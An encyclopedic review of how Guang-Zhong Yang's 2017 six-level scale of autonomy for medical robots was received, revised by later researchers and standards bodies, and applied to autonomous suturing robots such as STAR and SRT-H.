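# How Guang-Zhong Yang's levels of autonomy for medical robots were received and used, 2017 to 2026

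## The 2017 proposal and the questions it left open

Medical robots do physical work on patients or for them. Some hold and move surgical instruments; others power artificial legs, guide rehabilitation exercises or help in hospitals and homes. They differ considerably in how much they do without a human. Since 2017, researchers have often described that difference using six levels of autonomy, from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy).

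Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* (2017), a two-page editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. Yang edited the journal and directed the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery at Imperial College London. Most of the eleven co-authors were engineers at universities and hospitals in the United States and Canada. The others included a neurosurgeon, a White House innovation fellow and James Cambias, a science fiction writer.

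Halcyon, a nonprofit in Washington, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, held four discussions of robotics policy between October 2016 and June 2017. The editorial grew out of the second, which was about medicine. Halcyon's reprint of the editorial dates that meeting to 31 January 2017, six weeks before publication. The original acknowledgement gives 1 February 2016, presumably by mistake, since the series had not yet begun.

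According to Halcyon's *Shaping Robotics Policy for the 21st Century* (2017), the participants saw autonomy as a spectrum and found the word poorly defined in medical robotics. A person who moves a robot with a joystick may see no autonomy, even though the robot calculates how to carry out each command. One recommendation from the meeting was to define levels of autonomy for medical robots, as engineers had already done in transportation. Two staff members from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took part in the series, but neither signed the editorial.

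Yang and colleagues offered their levels as "one possible framework" to "stimulate discussions". They ran no experiment, rated no list of devices and gave no procedure for rating a device. Using the levels to classify a product therefore goes beyond what they promised.

### The six levels

The scale starts from teleoperation, in which the surgeon moves hand controls and the robot's instruments reproduce the movements inside the patient. The familiar example is the da Vinci system, which Halcyon describes as having four arms, three for surgical tools and one for a camera. The wristed tools have a greater range of motion than a human hand, but the surgeon controls their movements.

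| Level | Name | Who does what | Example in the editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robots; prostheses that respond to the user's command |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The robot gives mechanical guidance or support; the human keeps continuous control | Surgical robots with virtual fixtures; leg devices with balance control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot performs a specific task that a human starts | The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it |
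| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects one or approves the robot's choice | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's desire to move and adjusts itself |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises | A "robotic resident" operating under an attending surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" that performs an entire operation |

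Some teleoperated robots scale motion, so that a large movement of the surgeon's hand becomes a small one at the tip of the instrument. Yang and colleagues kept these robots at Level 0 because the output still represents the motion the surgeon wants. A robot reaches Level 1 when it adds some assistance of its own while the surgeon still steers the whole time. One example is a virtual fixture, a software limit that can keep the instrument away from a nerve or guide it along a line.

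The surgeon's control is continuous at Level 1 and discrete at Level 2. At Level 2, the surgeon gives an instruction, watches, and steps in if something goes wrong. The suturing example came from published work on the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research system that sews intestine under supervision.

Level 3 begins where the robot works out how to do the task. In the suturing example, the surgeon has already decided where the stitches should run. A Level 3 robot would produce one or more plans, wait for a human to pick or approve one, and then carry it out without close oversight. The prosthetic leg is an odd example of Level 3 because it adjusts "without any direct attention from the wearer", so the wearer neither selects nor approves a strategy.

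At Level 4 the robot makes medical decisions, and Yang and his co-authors compared it to a resident, a surgeon in training, who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision. They did not explain what makes a decision medical rather than strategic, and some decisions, such as how much tissue to remove around a tumour, seem to be both.

Level 5 removes the human supervisor, and its definition covers two different machines: one that can perform an entire operation and, on what Yang and his co-authors present as a broad reading, one that can perform every procedure a general surgeon performs. A robot that could remove gallbladders unsupervised but do nothing else would qualify under the narrow reading, but under the broad one it would have no obvious place on the scale. This ambiguity had no practical importance in 2017, since Yang and his co-authors regarded any robotic surgeon as science fiction.

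### The model: levels for cars

Yang and colleagues took the idea of autonomy levels from road vehicles. They cited *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which also has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels differ in which parts of driving the human handles and which the system handles. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it also deals with its own failures, for example by pulling over and parking, but it operates only within set conditions, such as one city district or low speeds. Level 5 has no such limits.

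The medical scale kept the number of levels in SAE International's driving scale and the names "conditional", "high" and "full", but not the elements that define SAE's levels. The boundary between SAE Levels 3 and 4 depends on who must act when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. The medical definitions have no equivalent criterion. In the suturing example, the surgeon intervenes as needed, but above Level 2 the definitions do not specify who must rescue a task that goes wrong halfway. Unlike a car, which can often stop at the roadside, an operation often cannot be stopped before it is finished.

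The level names can also mislead readers because cars and medical robots share them but use them differently. "Conditional" in a car means that a human stands by to take over, while in a medical robot it means that a human has chosen or approved the plan. A doctor still supervises a Level 4 surgical robot, but the person in a Level 4 car is a passenger, so readers who apply the car meaning will think medical Level 4 is more independent than it is.

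SAE International also advised against two words that the medical scale depends on. It avoided "autonomous" because people use it for anything from independent decision-making to any automation at all, and it strongly discouraged loose use of "control" because the word means different things in law and in engineering. Yang and colleagues named their scale after autonomy and defined the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 in terms of control. The car scale was also unfinished, and its 2021 revision had to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4, as the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

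Yang and his coauthors saw the largest weakness of the analogy with cars. Cars all do roughly the same task on roads, but in medical robotics, they wrote, "the spectrum of tasks, environments, technology, and risk is practically limitless". They called this the key issue for the field and wanted general categories as a first step toward dealing with it.

### The regulatory argument

Yang and colleagues thought the levels mattered mainly because they expected regulation to change as robots became more autonomous. They argued that the risk of a malfunction that harms a patient would grow as human oversight decreased and the robot did more of the perception and decision-making.

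In 2017 the FDA reviewed surgical robots through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* explains that the two need not be identical and that the comparison covers intended use, design, performance and safety, among other things. Devices that sustain life or present a potential unreasonable risk of injury fall into Class III and generally need premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent application the agency requires. Yang and colleagues predicted that some future robots would fall into Class III.

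They put the cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and about $94 million through PMA. The 510(k) route took 10 months on average and PMA took 54, a difference that could deter start-ups in particular.

These numbers come from Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, a survey, backed by industry and venture capital associations, of 204 device companies. The editorial dates the survey to 2014. The 10 months run from the first filing, but the 54 months run from the company's first communication with the FDA. Makower and colleagues found an average of 31 months from first communication to clearance for 510(k) companies that had talked to the agency about a clinical study before filing. A robot with new autonomous functions might well need such a study, so 31 months against 54 is the fairer comparison.

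On average, companies spent $24 million of the $31 million, and $75 million of the $94 million, on stages linked to the FDA. They spent the remaining $7 million or so and $19 million or so on everything else, so the PMA products were more expensive projects even apart from the regulator. These averages therefore don't show what the same robot would cost on each route.

The editorial also omits a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA can manage without PMA. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency places such a device in Class I or II, and later devices of the same type can use it as their predicate for 510(k). A first autonomous suturing robot might therefore go through De Novo and its successors through 510(k), all without PMA. The route depends on a device's risk and whether it has a predicate, so a robot's level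 of autonomy matters only through its effect on those two factors. Later reviews of marketed robots provide evidence for testing the editorial's prediction of a move to PMA.

Yang and his coauthors argued that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, is both a medical device and a practitioner of medicine. The FDA regulates devices but not medical practice, which they said is the responsibility of medical societies. They suggested that the FDA certify that the robot's design is safe, and that the medical establishment license or certify the robot as it does human surgeons.

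This would be a new sort of licence. FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approved PMA as "in effect, a private license" to market a particular device, whereas a surgeon's licence certifies one person's competence. Yang and colleagues did not say whether a robot's licence would apply to the design, to each machine or to each version of the software. Their hesitation over Level 4 is understandable, since they also wrote that the physician remains in control "to a significant extent" from Level 1 through Level 4. If that is right, the supervising doctor is the one practising medicine, and the case for licensing the robot begins only at Level 5.

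Some readers soon treated the proposal as more definite than it was. *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist*, The Register's news report on the editorial, presented the levels as a guide to how much scrutiny each robot needs and placed Levels 4 and 5 outside the FDA's authority. The editorial had not assigned an approval route to any level, and under its scheme the FDA would still have checked a robot surgeon's design.

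They also predicted that specialists would shift toward diagnosis and decision-making, perhaps losing manual skill, and that patients would accept more risk from medical robots once self-driving cars were common.

### Boundaries, devices and tasks

The 2017 definitions are not enough on their own to determine a robot's level. They do not specify how often a surgeon must give commands before control counts as continuous. If the suturing robot displayed its planned stitches and waited for the surgeon to press a button, it would arguably move from Level 2 to Level 3, although it would sew exactly as before. Radiotherapy is also hard to classify. Halcyon cites it as a case where decisions stay with the physician, because the computer only calculates the machine settings that deliver a prescribed dose. But if a clinician approves those settings before treatment, the arrangement closely resembles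 Level 3.

The editorial's co-authors seem to have disagreed about which levels existing technology had reached. The editorial describes some devices and procedures as "already at Level 3". In Western University's *Rules needed to guide rapidly evolving field of medical robotics* (2017), published the same day, co-author Rajni Patel placed the technology then in use in the first two levels, no autonomy or limited assistance. Patel put some current research, such as automated suturing, at the third level, which is Level 2 when counting from zero. The editorial's claim may have rested on powered prostheses, its only example of Level 3, but the text does not make this clear.

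According to SAE International's standard, its levels are also "assigned, rather than measured", and no complete set of tests could verify one. But a manufacturer assigns an SAE level by answering fixed questions about who steers, who watches the road and who handles a failure. The medical scale came with no such questions and did not specify who should assign a level.

Using a single scale for prostheses and surgical robots causes a different problem. The wearer of a prosthetic leg is both patient and operator, and no doctor is there to supervise its steps, so "medical decisions under supervision" has no clear meaning for such a device. The examples for Levels 4 and 5 are all surgical. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that Level 3 could pose very different technical and regulatory problems in a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. Halcyon's report, published six months after the editorial,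 went further and recommended defining the levels differently in different contexts.

Even within surgery, one machine may work at several levels. In a single operation, a robot could copy the surgeon's hand movements during dissection (Level 0), hold the instruments clear of an artery (Level 1) and then sew the final join itself (Level 2). Under SAE International's rule for cars, the level belongs to whichever feature is switched on at the time, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Yang and colleagues gave no equivalent rule. Rating a robot by its highest level would give the same rating to a machine that automates one row of stitches and one that automates most of an operation, while rating it by what it does most of the time would leave out the stitches. The choice would also matter to patients, because Halcyon recommended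 telling them the levels of autonomy involved in their procedure.

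## Attempts to make the levels precise, 2017 to 2022

In May 2017, two months after the editorial by Yang and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on autonomy in medical equipment. IEC writes safety standards for electrical devices, and it prepared the guidance with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), which engineers usually cite as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, gives manufacturers ways to assess a machine's "degree of autonomy". *Autonomy for surgical robots*, a post on the blog SurgRob, called the editorial's levels "very much in line" with the IEC guidance. But the editorial rates a whole robot, while the guidance starts from separate functions.

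A joint working group of the two organisations spent about six years on the report. The group had expected autonomy to separate medical robots from other medical equipment, but then realised that some ordinary equipment has a degree of autonomy too. One of its worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, which reads a patient's heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed.

### Four questions about one suture

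IEC's method divides a task into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what happens. Each function can be performed by a human, a computer or both together. The division goes back to research by Kaber and Endsley on how people and computers share control of a system.

The table applies the four functions to a running suture, the editorial's own example of Level 2.

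| Function | Teleoperation | Surgeon marks every stitch; robot sews | Surgeon marks the line; robot places the stitches and sews | Robot places the stitches; surgeon approves them; robot sews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |
| Execute | Surgeon | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
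| 2017 level | 0 | 2 | 2 | Arguably 3 |

Both middle arrangements are at Level 2, although in one of them the robot also decides where the stitches go. In the last column, the approval step that arguably raises the robot to Level 3 also returns selection to the surgeon, so the robot's level goes up even though it does less on its own.

If each of the four functions belongs to either the surgeon or the robot, there are sixteen possible arrangements, more than six levels can distinguish. The four questions still leave room for judgement because the answers depend on what counts as an option. In the table, the option is the position of each stitch. If the option is instead the line along which the stitches run, the surgeon generates and selects it in the third column as well.

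IEC offered a descriptive, a binary and a weighted method for turning the answers into a degree. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, noted that it gave no conversion between them. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the guidance and report degrees that are not comparable. The guidance is also voluntary, and BSI's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), the British edition, rules it out as a basis for a testing procedure.

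Chinzei thought one of the report's most important messages was that risk does not necessarily rise or fall with the degree of autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation in the editorial that risk would grow as human oversight decreased. The IEC working group listed faster reactions and more consistent procedures among the possible benefits of autonomy, and both could make a machine safer. But autonomy can also cause accidents in new ways. Chinzei gave the example of an operator losing track of what the machine is doing, which has already caused fatal accidents in aviation.

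### A surgical standard that avoids the word "robot"

The first international safety standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, followed in July 2019. The draft put to a vote, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), had "medical robots for surgery" in its title. The final version, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), covers "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead.

The working group had two reasons for the change. IEC's earlier report defined a medical robot as having a degree of autonomy, but the group found that some surgical machines have none, so they are not robots by that definition. Regulators objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine, not the surgeon, was performing the operation.

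Chinzei, who led the project, explained that the standard contains no requirements specific to autonomy because the group wanted more experience before making any mandatory. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard without working out its robot's level or degree of autonomy. The standard covers hazards such as uncontrolled movement, collisions, leaking current and excessive heat. The draft revision, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), keeps "robotically assisted" in its title.

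### Haidegger's version of the six levels

Tamás Haidegger, an engineer at Óbuda University in Budapest, tried to bring the editorial's levels closer to the standards. He set out definitions in 2017. In *Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (2019), he presented a "practical scale" for current and future machines and argued that the lack of benchmarks and standards for autonomy was holding the field back. The table gives the 2017 definitions.

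| Level | Name | What the robot does | Change from the editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing at system level; the human generates, selects, executes and monitors | Teleoperated robots no longer belong here |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Specific low-level functions, such as filtering out hand tremor | Now includes teleoperated robots |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Certain tasks or subtasks, such as drilling bone or closing a wound | Little change |
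| 3 | Supervised autonomy | A large section of the procedure, with low-level decisions, under human supervision | The editorial required a human to select or approve a strategy |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | A complete procedure on a plan that a human has approved; the human can only stop it | The editorial had the robot make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The whole job in all conditions, including some in which the best human would fail | The editorial required only that no human be needed |

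Above Level 2, Haidegger's levels depend mostly on how much of the operation the robot performs. This is easier to observe than whether a decision is "medical", though "a large section" is still imprecise. Haidegger also moves human approval of a plan from Level 3, where the editorial placed it, to Level 4. Anyone who reads that a robot has reached Level 3 therefore needs to know which scale was used.

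Haidegger also specified who must act when a task goes wrong partway through, which the editorial had left open. A Level 4 robot must be able to finish the task even if the human fails to respond properly to a request to intervene. This is very hard to do on soft tissue, which bleeds and moves.

Haidegger's definition also made level 5 harder to reach, because it requires superhuman skill as well as independence. A robot that operated alone and only matched a good surgeon would meet the editorial's definition but not Haidegger's.

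### Human control within a level

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, kept the editorial's levels but argued that two robots at the same level can require quite different things of the surgeon. They asked what the robot does by itself, where in the body it does it, and how. "Where" mainly separates rigid anatomy, such as bone, from soft tissue, which shifts with breathing and blood flow. "How" covers the robot's methods, such as following a fixed plan or using behaviour learned from data.

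Ficuciello and colleagues took their ethical standard, meaningful human control, from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but not meaningfully in control. Ficuciello and colleagues applied the idea to Levels 0 to 3 and set Levels 4 and 5 aside as too speculative.

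At Level 0 the surgeon has meaningful control by design, since the robot only tries to reproduce the surgeon's intended movement more exactly. At Level 1 a virtual fixture may resist the surgeon's intended movement, so the surgeon must be able to override it and have enough time and information to decide whether to do so. If the robot worked out the fixture's forbidden region by machine learning, the surgeon has to check it more often than if the surgeon had drawn it.

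For Level 2 they compared ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a hip replacement, with STAR, which operates on intestine. Both perform a task while a surgeon watches. Bone stays where the planning scan showed it and the robot can measure it precisely, but intestine moves and changes shape, so STAR's supervisor must check more often and also judge whether the robot is adapting correctly. The level does not reflect this difference, although it probably matters more to the supervisor than the difference between some neighbouring levels.

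Level 3 requires the surgeon to understand why the robot proposes a strategy, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. Approving a plan without understanding it would be an automatic response to a prompt. Ficuciello and colleagues suggested that future robots might have to explain their plans, especially plans they had learned.

They also asked whether human approval is always good for the patient. When an aneurysm bleeds severely, a robot might stabilise the patient faster if it didn't have to wait for approval. For such cases they proposed a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot plans and carries out a limited emergency task without anyone's permission. As of 2019, no robot had reached this level.

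The proposal is sensible, but the new level's place on the scale is doubtful. The emergency robot does less of the operation than a Level 4 robot, which performs all of it, but it has more freedom from human control, because a doctor supervises the Level 4 robot. Adding another level does not resolve whether the emergency robot belongs above or below Level 4.

### Planning as the dividing line

In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues complained that nobody had clearly mapped the levels to specific surgical functions and that the terms in use were ambiguous. Their review sorted surgical research by level, from virtual fixtures at Level 1, through suturing and tissue removal, to the planning of whole interventions.

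They began by separating automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic system makes small adjustments to changing conditions and fails when the changes are too large. An autonomous one can make a new plan, for which it needs some knowledge of the situation. Their upper levels follow from this:

- At Level 2 the robot carries out a task but sets none of the parameters of the plan, which come from the surgeon.
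- At Level 3 it plans a single task, gets the surgeon's approval, and updates the plan as it works.
- At Level 4 it plans a sequence of tasks, carries them out and replans if necessary, under a surgeon's supervision.

This is clearer than the editorial's contrast between strategies and medical decisions, and it gives an engineer something to check. Oddly, it also makes Level 2, commonly called "task autonomy", automatic, and autonomy proper begins at Level 3.

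Suturing shows how hard it is to separate Level 2 from Level 3. Attanasio and colleagues put STAR's early work at Level 2 because the surgeon had to draw the outline of the suture. But in its automatic mode STAR calculated where each stitch should enter the tissue, which is surely a parameter of the plan. They put another system at Level 3 because it planned the needle's path and entry points itself, although there too the surgeon first marked the region to be sewn. Ficuciello and colleagues had already used STAR as an example of both levels, Level 2 for carrying out the task and Level 3 for generating the suture plan.

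By 2021, Level 3 could mean that a human approves the robot's strategy, that the robot performs a large part of the operation, or that it plans and replans one task. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) recommended universal standards for autonomy levels to make it clearer who is responsible when people and robots work together. A shared definition would help, but it couldn't settle responsibility by itself. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, a surgeon is to blame for a robot's error if better supervision might have prevented it, and what counts as proper supervision varies within a level.

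Two examples in Attanasio and colleagues' review show that a machine's level indicates little about its readiness. The review described, under Level 4, an experiment in which a robot felt for a hidden tumour in a phantom, cut it out and sealed the wound with glue, without help from the operator. The robot succeeded half the time. A water-jet device described under Level 2 was already removing prostate tissue from patients.

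### Three scores instead of one

Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, responded to this sort of problem by adding two scales. They adapted a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework that scores unmanned vehicles on their independence from humans, the complexity of their surroundings and the complexity of their mission. The surgical version keeps Haidegger's levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, and scores environment and task from 1 to 5 each.

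The environment score has five levels: a training board (1), simple surgical phantoms (2), realistic rigid anatomy (3), realistic soft tissue (4) and tissue whose structure changes during the work (5). A phantom or removed tissue can in principle score as high as a living body, but the example given for 5 is a living body with all its natural movements. The task score runs from simple training exercises (1) to complex surgery that requires clinical knowledge and anticipation, such as stopping acute bleeding (5).

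Researchers had automated peg transfer, a standard exercise in which trainees move small objects between pegs, more often than any other training task. It can be compared with suturing in a live animal if the robot does each task alone while a human supervises.

| Application | Autonomy | Environment | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg transfer on a training board | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suturing in a live animal | 2 | 5 | 4 |

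The two robots have the same level on the single scale, but one handles rigid objects on a board, and a person can pick up any it drops. The other has to pass a needle through wet tissue that moves as the animal breathes, and a bad stitch may leak. Anyone judging how close a laboratory is to treating patients would learn more from the second and third numbers than from the first.

One fault in the new scales is that Nagy and Haidegger's task score combines clinical relevance with cognitive difficulty, and a task can rank high on one and low on the other. They rank every surgical task above every training task, so removing damaged tissue scores 3 and a version of peg transfer with swapped rings scores 2. But by their own definitions, the training exercise may require the robot to understand the situation or predict what happens next, while the surgical task requires it at most to perceive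 its surroundings.

None of the three scores measures how well the robot performs. For that, Nagy and Haidegger recommended separate measures, such as success rate, accuracy, force on the tissue and reaction time. Reaction time matters more as autonomy increases. At Level 2, where they placed current research, the surgeon has to notice when something goes wrong. From Level 3 up, the robot has to detect the problem and either solve it or hand over to a surgeon whose attention may have drifted. They found that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely tested this handover, so much of the research could not show whether its robots were ready for a higher level.

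### Should research climb the levels at all?

In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption behind all these refinements, that more autonomy is worth having. They wanted "robot-enhanced surgery", in which the robot learns to infer the surgeon's intentions, skill and fatigue and helps accordingly, for instance by nudging the surgeon's hand toward a better path.

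Battaglia and colleagues based their argument on control engineering. An automatic controller compares what is happening with what should be happening and corrects the difference, typically 100 to 1,000 times a second. For surgery, it would need a mathematical model of good operating, which nobody has. Researchers can tell experts from novices by the smoothness of their movements, but judging skill during an operation remains an open problem. Battaglia and colleagues also observed that most robots in or near clinical use are near one end of the scale or the other. They suggested that these designs are easier because the engineer leaves out either the machine's intelligence or the unpredictable human.

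The missing model is also a problem for Battaglia and colleagues' own proposal, because a robot that guides a surgeon's hand needs a standard for good movement too. The evidence for adaptive guidance was thin. In the first such study on a surgical robot, eight novices who had the robot's help learned faster than eight who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Battaglia and colleagues also describe autonomy as removing the surgeon from the loop, which fits only Level 5 of the 2017 scale.

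The case for autonomy is stronger for tasks that people do badly or cannot do at all. Attanasio and colleagues give the example of a magnetically steered colonoscope, whose tip has to bend back on itself to look backwards. Human operators find it extremely hard to predict the changes in the magnetic field that would bend the tip this way. An algorithm can track the tip and adjust the magnet continuously, which is a more direct solution than helping the operator to do so by hand.

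Ficuciello and colleagues make a similar case for microsurgery, where surgeons join tiny vessels and nerves at the limit of what a human hand can do. Few surgeons have the training, and demand is growing as populations age. A robot that filters out tremor would help those few work better, but one that could join the vessels itself might let many more surgeons offer the operation.

Neither side had evidence from patients. Battaglia and colleagues found no study of how a robot's level of autonomy affects patient outcomes, and Attanasio and colleagues, who were far more optimistic, acknowledged that autonomy had shown a clear advantage in only a few laboratory experiments. The microsurgery argument also has a problem, because if only an expert microsurgeon can tell when an automated anastomosis is going wrong, the less experienced surgeons whom the robot is supposed to help are not qualified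 to supervise it. Ficuciello and colleagues raised this problem themselves and left open whether training could solve it.

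## Autonomous suturing as a test of the levels, 2016 to 2026

The developers of STAR, the intestine-sewing robot behind the editorial's Level 2 example, later rebuilt it to work inside the abdomen and plan more of the sewing itself. Both versions perform an anastomosis, which joins two cut ends of intestine, so comparing them is a good test of whether the levels reflect an increase in autonomy.

### STAR in 2016

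In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), Shademan, Decker and colleagues tested STAR in open surgery, on pig tissue and in living pigs. They held the intestine still outside the body. The robot located it with a near-infrared and three-dimensional camera, calculated a single line of stitches and sewed it while an operator monitored every step. They reported that STAR achieved better results than expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot.

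Children's National, the hospital that developed STAR, announced in *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible* that the technology removes the surgeon's hands from the procedure. But STAR placed only 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment by the operator. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, the roboticist Blake Hannaford called the result "semi-autonomous suturing" and pointed out that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds. The STAR team replied that they had chosen the task only to prove that an autonomous robot could operate on soft tissue.

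### How the 2022 version works

In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the task to laparoscopic surgery, in which the instruments enter through small openings. The camera's view is more limited, the instruments have less room, and the bowel moves as the animal breathes.

A surgeon first cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends side by side on threads and places fluorescent markers at the corners. One robot arm carries the camera and another carries the suturing tool. The work then goes as follows:

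1. The operator requests a plan. A neural network tracks the markers and detects the pause between breaths.
2. During the pause, the robot projects a pattern of light onto the bowel and builds a three-dimensional model of its surface.
3. The robot calculates two plans for the stitches between the markers. Both space the stitches 3 mm apart, but one adds extra stitches at the corners to prevent leaks. The robot also predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and it replaces unusable plans.
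4. The operator chooses a plan.
5. The robot moves to the first stitch, timing its arrival for a pause in breathing, and drives the needle through. This takes half a second, and the tissue stays still for a little over one. An assistant clears the loose thread and the robot pulls the stitch tight.
6. The robot images the markers again. If one has moved more than 3 mm, the robot prompts the operator to request a new plan. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one.

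The limit is 3 mm because a larger shift would exceed half the width of the tool's jaw, and the next stitch would probably land in the wrong place. When a stitch misses, the operator moves the tool slightly and repeats the stitch.

The 2016 version had no choice of plans, no prompts to replan and no way of dealing with breathing.

### Results in phantoms and pigs

Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with four surgeons on pieces of artificial bowel, called phantoms. A moving platform imitated breathing, and the researchers pulled the bowel out of shape three times during each test. The surgeons sewed by hand with laparoscopic instruments and also with a da Vinci robot.

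| | STAR | Surgeons by hand | Surgeons with da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time in minutes | 55 | 51 | 32 |

STAR got 83% of its stitches right at the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than the surgeons did. It was much slower than the da Vinci, mostly because replanning and supervision added about 20 minutes per sample.

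The row for corrections compares surgeons pulling back their own badly placed needles with an operator correcting STAR's misses. STAR's low figure is good evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence of autonomy, because a human still stepped in about four times per sample.

The team then operated on four living pigs, and a surgeon sewed the bowel of a fifth by hand as a control. STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 57% for the surgeon. It took 62 minutes on average, while the surgeon took 25.6. The improvement over the 57.8% of 2016 is large in phantoms but modest in animals, although the laparoscopic task is harder.

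After a week, the researchers inflated the healed joins to see when they would leak. The control and two of STAR's joins reached the test's limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, which seems generous given those two results and a single control animal. They had kept the number of animals low for ethical reasons. De Momi and Segato, in *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*, also listed the single control among the study's limitations.

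The same robot also worked with less autonomy in the animal tests, which were the harder setting. To protect the pigs, the operator adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve the firing of the needle. The robot offered fewer plans, replanned less often and moved under stricter speed limits.

### STAR's level

Saeidi and colleagues criticised the 2017 levels as "broad in scope" and said they lacked concrete metrics to separate one level from the next. They preferred Haidegger's 2019 version, which they considered more empirical because its levels depend on the type or quantity of work the robot does.

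They put the 2016 robot at Level 2. They described the 2022 robot's autonomy as "enhanced" but gave no level number. In Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann* (2022), however, the two co-authors called its control scheme "conditional autonomy", the editorial's name for Level 3.

The 2022 robot fits the editorial's Level 3 almost word for word, since it generates strategies and a human selects one. The choice is narrow, though. The two plans differ only at the corners, and the markers still fix where the seam begins and ends, much as the surgeon indicates the line of the suture in the editorial's Level 2 example. Yang and colleagues also expected a Level 3 robot to work without close oversight, but STAR's operator has to watch for missed stitches.

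Haidegger's Level 3 requires the robot to perform a large section of the procedure, which Saeidi and colleagues paraphrased as most of it. They gave an anastomosis as an example of a procedure, and by that standard STAR reaches Level 3. But each pig's operation lasted about four hours, and the robot's part took roughly one. If the whole operation counts as the procedure, STAR performed one task within it, which is Level 2.

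Classifying the robots by the share of stitches they placed unaided doesn't show the improvement either. The 2016 robot placed 57.8% of its stitches unaided, also a majority, so it too would reach Level 3. The extra approvals in the pig surgeries don't change the level under either definition, because a human still approved the robot's plan, as the editorial requires, and the robot still placed most of the stitches without correction.

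Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, rated the 2016 robot Level 3 on the 2017 scale, one level above its developers' own rating. They describe a robot that prompts the surgeon about a new plan when the tissue shifts. Only the later version did that, so they seem to have treated the two versions as one.

### A robot that corrects its own mistakes

STAR follows a procedure that engineers wrote. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, instead trained a da Vinci robot to imitate recorded demonstrations. Their system performs one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping shut and then cutting the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder. They tested it on organs removed from pigs.

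SRT-H uses two neural networks. The first takes recent camera images and produces two short instructions in English, one for the next task and one for correcting a mistake, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also selects which of the two to pass to the second network, which turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The first network issues new instructions every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

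The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. According to the developers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), in some demonstrations a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example after a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

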